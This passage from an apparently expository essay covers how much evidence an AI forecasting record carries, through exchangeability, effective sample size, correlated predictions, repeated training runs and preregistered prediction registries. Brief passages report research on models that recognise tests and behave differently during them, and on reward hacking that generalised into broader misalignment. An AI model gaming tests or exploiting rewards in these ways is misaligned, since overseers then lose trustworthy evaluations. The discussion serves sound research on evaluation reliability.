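All of these calculations assume that generations are *exchangeable*, meaning that relabelling them wouldn't change any probabilities assigned in advance. Steady improvement in scores doesn't necessarily violate this, because the forecaster's errors can still be exchangeable if the forecasts already allow for the trend.

Littlewood and Strigini separate two sources of error in any forecast of this type. The record is only a sample from a population, such as the products of one company, and the new case may not belong to that population because it may have some important feature that none of the earlier cases had. A larger sample reduces only the sampling error. Similarly, Jackson and White (2018) note in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* that the formula for the prediction interval requires the new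 case to come from the same distribution as the old ones, which nobody can test because the new case is still hypothetical.

Exchangeability can fail when developers adopt a new training method. A theory that correctly describes how models improve with more pretraining may not apply to a model that gets most of its ability from a later stage of training. New methods and tools can also produce behaviour that no earlier model showed. For example, a forecaster who listed only the misbehaviours of models before GPT-5.1 would have left out calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues warn readers not to treat their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do, such as a change in the tools they can use.

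A jump in scale can take a theory outside the range in which anyone has tested it. If each of three generations used about three times as much computing power as the one before, the theory's record on them is some evidence about how it will do after the next threefold increase. It is much weaker evidence about a hundredfold increase, because many different curves pass close to the same three points and diverge beyond them.

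The most serious failure of exchangeability may occur when a model operates in a setting where people can't correct its errors. Past records come from models whose mistakes users and developers could notice and fix. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) describes a related difficulty: some of the most important questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, resolve only when it is too late to act on the answer. No forecaster can have a record on such questions, and a good record on ordinary ones is no substitute if models behave differently when their errors can't be corrected. Kaur considers a model that recognizes it is being tested and adopts a single policy for how to behave during tests. Every result then depends on that choice, so all the tests together can't provide more information than the choice does.

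Forecasters who assume nothing will change also benefit from the rarity of such breaks. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. It takes 50 years on average to occur, and until then, people who put the chance near zero have better records than people who correctly say 2%. Similarly, if each AI generation had a 10% chance of breaking the established pattern, three generations in a row would pass without a break 73% of the time. In those cases, a forecaster who always predicted that the pattern would continue would have a perfect record.

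Some simple arithmetic shows why a larger effective sample size can't repair this. Let c be the probability that the next generation belongs with the earlier ones, and let u be the chance of failure if it does not. The total chance of failure is

c × (chance estimated from the record) + (1 − c) × u.

If c is 0.9 and u is 0.5, the second term is 5%. If the rule of succession supplies the first term, the total is 23% after three clean generations and 7.8% after 30. It is still just above 5% after a thousand, because the effective sample size affects only the first term. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious version for engineers, which assumes that a system will fail whenever a key assumption is false. That makes u equal to 1, so with the same c the total could never fall below 10%.

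Williams and colleagues' simulations involve both kinds of problem. A serious failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The researchers could reduce this problem by running a larger simulation, or by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias. Neither would help detect a failure that only a new tool provokes if the old conversations never used a similar tool.

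A record can provide evidence about c and u if it includes earlier breaks. Suppose developers have changed their main training method once during a record of six generations, and the forecaster's predictions held both before and after. This record contains one trial, not six, of whether the predictions hold through a change of method. The rule of succession then gives a 1/3 chance that they will fail at the next change. This estimate assumes that the two changes are alike, which is again a matter of judgement.

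### Reasoning from mechanism

Understanding a process can justify a prediction, as can counting past outcomes. Laplace used the rule of succession to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, but added that someone who understands what governs the days and seasons should be far more confident than the count alone would justify. Similarly, a forecaster with a record of only three generations might argue that the predictions follow from a well-tested account of how training works. If that account still applies to the next model, the number of past generations hardly matters.

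This is a good argument in many branches of engineering. People drive across the first bridge built to a new design without waiting to see how other copies hold up. Littlewood and Strigini list several reasons for such confidence. Designers have a well-understood theory of how structures behave, and they design for more stress than the structure will meet. This margin works because structures behave continuously, so a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 50. Designers also change little from one design to the next and keep designs simple enough to analyse.

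Software that has run without failure is a harder case. Aviation rules required certain failures in civil aircraft to occur less than once in a billion hours. This is not an absurd standard, since it still allows about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini ask how much testing would show that a program meets it. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a program will run for another t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, is

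t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run without failure has an even chance of running for as long again. Even odds of a billion further hours therefore require a billion hours of testing, or more than 100,000 years. After a test of 1,000 hours, the chance of a further million hours without failure is about 0.1%. A tester who wants even odds of a million hours, but can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe before starting that the system will last that long.

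That prior belief would have to come from knowledge of the mechanism, and most of the usual engineering reasons for such a belief apply poorly to software. Programs tend to fail on particular combinations of inputs, not under excessive load, so engineers often have no measurable stress to build a safety margin against. Nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. Even small improvements are risky, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that in some large systems, a further repair eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

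In a follow-up, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that faster computers allow far longer simulated tests. But as the statistical limit recedes, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging outputs can be trusted. They also reject the common belief that their earlier work set a fixed limit on what anyone can show about software, since the limit depends on the system and on what people know about systems of that kind.

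Even for software, knowing how a system works can support conclusions that counting outcomes cannot. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes an approach by Littlewood and John Rushby in which the structure of a system determines the form of its failure probability. One example is a safety system with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. One channel is complex, and the other is so simple that it may contain no faults at all. Both can fail on the same use only if the complex channel fails and the simple one has a fault. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 uses and there is a 1% chance that the simple channel has any fault, the chance that both fail on a given use is at most 1 in 100,000, provided that doubts about the two figures are unrelated. Showing this by testing the whole system would take several hundred thousand uses without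 a failure.

The argument works because the engineers know which assumptions it needs and can check them separately. An AI forecast based on mechanism deserves similar weight if its assumptions are also known and can be checked separately. OpenAI's simulations partly meet this standard. They run the new model itself, so they don't need to assume that it was trained like its predecessors. They do need realistic requests and tools, and OpenAI can check both. A change of training method therefore threatens these forecasts less than it threatens a trend line drawn through earlier models, but a new kind of tool is still a serious threat to them.

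A theory that models will simply keep improving as before has no such advantage. Its evidence is the record, so using it as a reason to trust the record more would count the same results twice. To justify more confidence than the rule of succession gives, the forecaster needs separate evidence for the mechanism, such as experiments that changed one cause at a time. The forecaster also needs to have stated in advance the conditions under which the mechanism would stop working.

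## Building a record that carries more independent evidence

Before the next models appear, a forecaster can decide which models to cover, what to predict about them and what to write down. These choices can affect the effective sample size more than the number of predictions does.

### Where to spend the effort

Suppose a forecaster has made ten predictions about each of three generations from developer A, with ρ = 0.3. The table compares ways to extend this record. The third column treats all generations as independent. The last column uses the correlations from the earlier family tree, which are 0.4 between A's generations and 0.2 between generations from different developers.

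| Extension | New predictions | n_eff, independent generations | n_eff, shared ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| Ten more about each existing generation | 30 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Ten about A's next generation | 10 | 10.8 | 5.5 |
| Ten about a rival's generation | 10 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Ten about a generation from each of three rivals | 30 | 16.2 | 8.2 |

If the forecaster weights each generation by its own effective sample size, a single prediction about an independent new generation adds a full effective trial, more than the 30 predictions about existing generations add. Shared ancestry lowers every total but makes rivals' models relatively more valuable. A rival's generation adds 1.3 trials, compared with 0.6 for A's next one.

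Covering another generation has a fixed cost, such as getting access to the model and setting up tests. If this cost is C, each prediction costs c, and the forecaster makes m predictions per generation, the cost per effective trial is

(C + cm) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

It is lowest when

m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

At ρ = 0.3, the best number of predictions per generation is about five if setting up a generation takes as much work as making ten predictions, and about ten if it takes as much work as making 40. The formula assumes that there is always another generation to cover. Developers release only a few each year, so a forecaster who already covers all of them can only use extra effort to make more or better predictions about each.

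### Several developers and several base models

A forecaster who waits to see which models appear may favour those that suit their theory. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this by committing to a rule for choosing models that do not exist yet. On March 25, 2026, the researchers registered their analysis and decided to test mid-tier conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that came out after that date and appeared on the OpenRouter platform. They excluded mini, lite and other special-purpose versions. The first model to qualify, Grok 4.20, was used for the confirmatory test. Five later releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were used for exploratory follow-ups.

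xAI and Anthropic supplied two of the six models each, and OpenAI and Google one each. With a correlation of 0.2 between developers and 0.4 to 0.8 within them, the six count as 2.5 to 2.8 independent models.

A new base model should provide a more independent test than a retrained old one, but developers of closed models seldom disclose which base they used. With open-weight models, forecasters can choose the bases themselves. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) applied five post-training methods to three base models, using 11 data mixtures and three random seeds. That makes 495 combinations, but they provide only three trials of a claim about how base models in general respond to such training.

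### Repeated training runs

Forecasters can't rerun the training of a frontier model, but they can train or fine-tune smaller models several times with different random seeds. A seed determines choices such as a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. Runs that differ only in their seeds show how much a result depends on chance.

How much results vary between training runs depends heavily on the behaviour being measured. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek with three different seeds. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across the runs, which was larger than the effect of any change in data or recipe tested. The share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Yet all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, at an average length of 132 to 152 words. A prediction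 about accuracy could therefore have been correct largely because of the seed, while a prediction about the language of reasoning would have had the same outcome in every run. However, three runs are too few to estimate the variation in accuracy precisely, and the 95% interval for its standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

A single run can be misleading even when its result is statistically significant. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained three models to be accurate and measured how far their behaviour depended on their stated reasoning. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant within its own run, but two were positive and one was negative.

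Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, count each training run as one observation in their main comparison. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on coding problems that rewarded cheating, which also made it misbehave in unrelated situations. They then tested whether this misbehavior would still occur if the model was first given documents describing such cheating as acceptable. The documents made it worse. Four runs with them had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, and five runs without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so the p-value of 0.008 is the lowest this test can produce. More test conversations with the same nine models could not have lowered it. All nine runs started from the same model, so the result may not hold for others.

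Repeated pretraining is more expensive, and most of the evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Repeated runs may therefore be near-duplicates for predicting a total score but still provide separate information about particular answers. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found much larger differences in benchmark scores among 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when the order of the data was fixed. The differences varied by benchmark, and scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, were relatively stable.

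Repeated runs sample chance in training, but they share a recipe. Suppose half of the correlation within a generation comes from the recipe and half from the particular run. At ρ = 0.3, with ten predictions about each of R runs,

n_eff = 1 / [0.15 + 0.15/R + 0.07/R].

One run provides as much evidence as 2.7 independent trials, and five runs provide as much as 5.2. Adding more runs can never raise the total above 6.7, but five independent generations would provide as much evidence as 13.5 trials.

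Results from small runs may also fail to carry over to large ones. In the study by van der Wal and colleagues, the only two outliers were 410-million-parameter models, so a forecaster who had studied only smaller models would not have seen any. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) registered predictions about when individual runs would acquire an ability, and found that thresholds fitted to one kind of task did not work on another. For large models, *Signal and Noise* (2025) considers repeated runs too expensive and instead measures variation among the last checkpoints of one run. This checks for noise without additional training runs, but the checkpoints share a seed and are not separate trials.

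### Predicting differences within a generation

Some predictions concern a difference between two conditions, such as a model's error rate with and without extra reasoning. If something unusual about a model generation shifts both conditions equally, it cancels out of the difference.

*What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) compares two designs for models that control robots, each trained with the same five seeds. The scores had standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.5 points, but they rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.98. The first design led with every seed, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. Treating the ten runs as unrelated gives a 95% interval of −0.9 to 3.1 points for the average lead. Pairing them by seed narrows the interval to 0.5 to 1.7.

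If predicting differences lowered ρ from 0.3 to 0.1, the original 30 predictions would count as 15.8 trials instead of 8.1. That is almost as good as adding three independent generations.

The cancellation fails when the effect depends on the run. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a short stage of training on artificial data helps a model later. Across three seeds, the average gain on ordinary tasks stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 points. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

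Comparing many conditions with one baseline adds a new source of correlation, because an error in the baseline affects every comparison. If all the measurements are equally noisy, any two of the differences from the baseline have a correlation of 0.5. For predictions with even odds, the correlation between hits is then about 0.33, no better than the original ρ. Measuring a separate baseline for each comparison avoids this.

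Comparisons within the same model can also reduce confusion about causes. In 2026, researchers who had built a benchmark of emotional-support conversations found that reasoning models scored about two points out of ten lower than chat models on holding back unwanted advice, but this compared different models. When they switched reasoning on and off within each of 11 models, five scores rose and six fell. The average change was +0.17, with an interval of −0.17 to 0.57, and the researchers withdrew their claim that reasoning does harm.

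However, a correct prediction about the effect of reasoning provides little evidence about how fast models improve. Differences between models are useful only if the forecaster's theory is about those differences.

### Predictions that do not all follow from one guess

A forecaster can make a record riskier and more impressive by deriving every prediction from one guess. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine someone in 2023 who gives each side an even chance of winning the next US presidential election. This forecaster could pick a winner and base every prediction about politics in 2025 on that choice. The record would be excellent half the time and fail completely otherwise, so it would be much more likely to top a ranking than a record of honest probabilities. Predictions about an AI model can similarly depend on a guess that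 its developer will lengthen one stage of training.

To avoid this, the forecaster can note which assumption each prediction would cast doubt on if the prediction failed, and then spread the predictions over several assumptions. Suppose predictions about the same generation have a correlation of 0.6 if they come from the same assumption and 0.1 if they come from different ones. Ten predictions from one assumption then count as 1.6 independent trials, while two from each of five assumptions count as 4.2. Rival theories should still disagree about each prediction, since variety alone does not make a prediction informative.

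The forecaster can record the expected correlation by answering a simple question: if one of these predictions failed, how likely would another be to come true? For two predictions that each have probability p, the answer is p(1 − ρ), so

ρ = 1 − (probability after a miss) / p.

Someone who would lower their probability for one prediction from 80% to 50% after learning that another had missed is assuming a ρ of 0.375 between the two. Asking how far a miss would lower the probability for several pairs of predictions, some that share an assumption and some that don't, gives a range of ρ to publish with the predictions.

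*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules small models retain during pretraining, shows how to keep such a record. The researchers committed each prediction and threshold to version control before the relevant data existed or before anyone had read it, and they added later changes as dated amendments. They put predictions that a faulty measurement made impossible to score in a separate category and never counted them as hits or misses. They also trained models with three more seeds and left them unexamined so that later predictions could be tested on fresh data. Williams and colleagues similarly published the amendments and errors in their forecasts for GPT-5.4.

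### A registry of 11 predictions

On May 25, 2026, the emotional-support benchmark team registered 11 predictions about models from five developers. Most concern advice restraint, or knowing when not to give advice. The team suspects that training models to be helpful makes them worse at this, while other behaviours stay stable.

| Release | Prediction | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Advice restraint of 6.8 to 8.2 | Helpfulness training |
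| Claude Opus 4.8 | Emotional calibration not below 7.5 | Stability |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Safety calibration of at least 9.0 | Stability |
| GPT-5.5 | Advice restraint of 5.5 to 7.5 | Helpfulness training |
| GPT-6 | 5.0 to 7.0, or 7.5 to 9.0 with training against sycophancy | Helpfulness training |
| Qwen3.7 | 7.0 to 8.0 if only part of the network is active at a time, otherwise 8.5 to 9.5 | Architecture |
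| DeepSeek-V4 | Lower advice restraint than V3.2 | Helpfulness training |
| GLM-5 | A fall of more than 0.3 from GLM-4.5, if trained for helpfulness | Helpfulness training |
| All | No fall of more than 0.5 on one other behaviour | Stability |
| All | No fall of more than 0.3 on another | Stability |
| All | Agreement between AI judges stays about the same | Measurement |

Grouping by release makes the registry look diverse, because only Opus 4.8 has several predictions of its own. With a ρ of 0.3 among those three, the 11 predictions are equivalent to 9.5 independent trials. But five predictions depend on the assumption about helpfulness training, and four depend on the assumption about stability. If ρ is 0.3 within those groups instead, the effective sample size falls to 5.9, and at 0.5 it falls to 4.5. Some predictions also overlap directly, since a sharp fall in Opus 4.8's safety score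 could make two of them fail.

Another common cause is that all the main scores come from one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On its scores, Sonnet 4.6 improved on its predecessor by 1.42 points in advice restraint. The gain was 1.00 with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 0.38 with GLM-5. Differences of this size could decide the outcome of several predictions.

The researchers promised to report every outcome in the final version of their paper, due between August and October 2026. The paper containing the registry already includes two relevant results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.30 higher than V3.2, and GLM-5 scored 1.66 higher than GLM-4.5-Air. If these versions count, the DeepSeek prediction has failed, and the GLM-5 prediction has also failed if its developer trained the model for helpfulness. If the measurements came before the registration, neither entry was a real prediction. Both results count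 against the same assumption, so they amount to fewer than two independent misses.

The scoring rules also leave some scores without a result. The prediction for Opus 4.8 fails only above 8.5 or below 6.5, but a score of 8.3 would not count as a hit either. This matters because the previous version, Opus 4.7, scored 8.44 after the researchers corrected a comparison based on only four shared scenarios. The condition about helpfulness training is hard for outsiders to check, and the registration has only an internal timestamp. A stronger registry would name the exact versions that count, use conditions that anyone can verify, and assign a result to every possible score.

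### A reporting form

Some studies of AI models already report clustering compactly. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026), a study of how often AI models recommend individual professionals, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.258, a design effect of 5.90 and an effective sample size of 407 out of 2,400 responses. A prediction record needs to report a few more items, because it has fewer clusters and its intraclass correlation is much less certain. The form below describes an invented record with three model generations from developer A and one from developer B.

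| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The forecaster can predict future generations from developers like A and B |
| Predictions | 40, all fixed before release |
| Releases, generations, developers | 5, 4 and 2 |
| Cluster and reason | Generation, because the claim covers new generations and two releases share a base model |
| ρ stated in advance | 0.1 to 0.5, with 0.3 as the central value |
| ρ estimated from the results | 0.08 (95% interval 0 to 0.72) |
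| n_eff if generations are independent | 20.6 at ρ = 0.1; 10.5 at 0.3; 7.0 at 0.5 |
| n_eff with shared ancestry (0.4 within A, 0.2 between A and B) | 13.9 at ρ = 0.1; 6.1 at 0.3; 3.9 at 0.5 |
| Overall hit rate | 31 of 40 (78%) |
| Hit rate for each generation | A1: 11 of 12 (92%); A2: 9 of 12 (75%); A3: 4 of 8 (50%); B1: 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Hit rate with one generation left out | Without A1: 71%; without A2: 79%; without A3: 84%; without B1: 75% |
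| Average of the generation hit rates | 76% (95% t interval 46% to 100%) |
| Amendments and unscorable predictions | One dated amendment; two unscorable predictions, not among the 40 |

The estimated ρ of 0.08 alone would give an effective sample size of about 23, but its interval is too wide to justify replacing the range the forecaster stated in advance.
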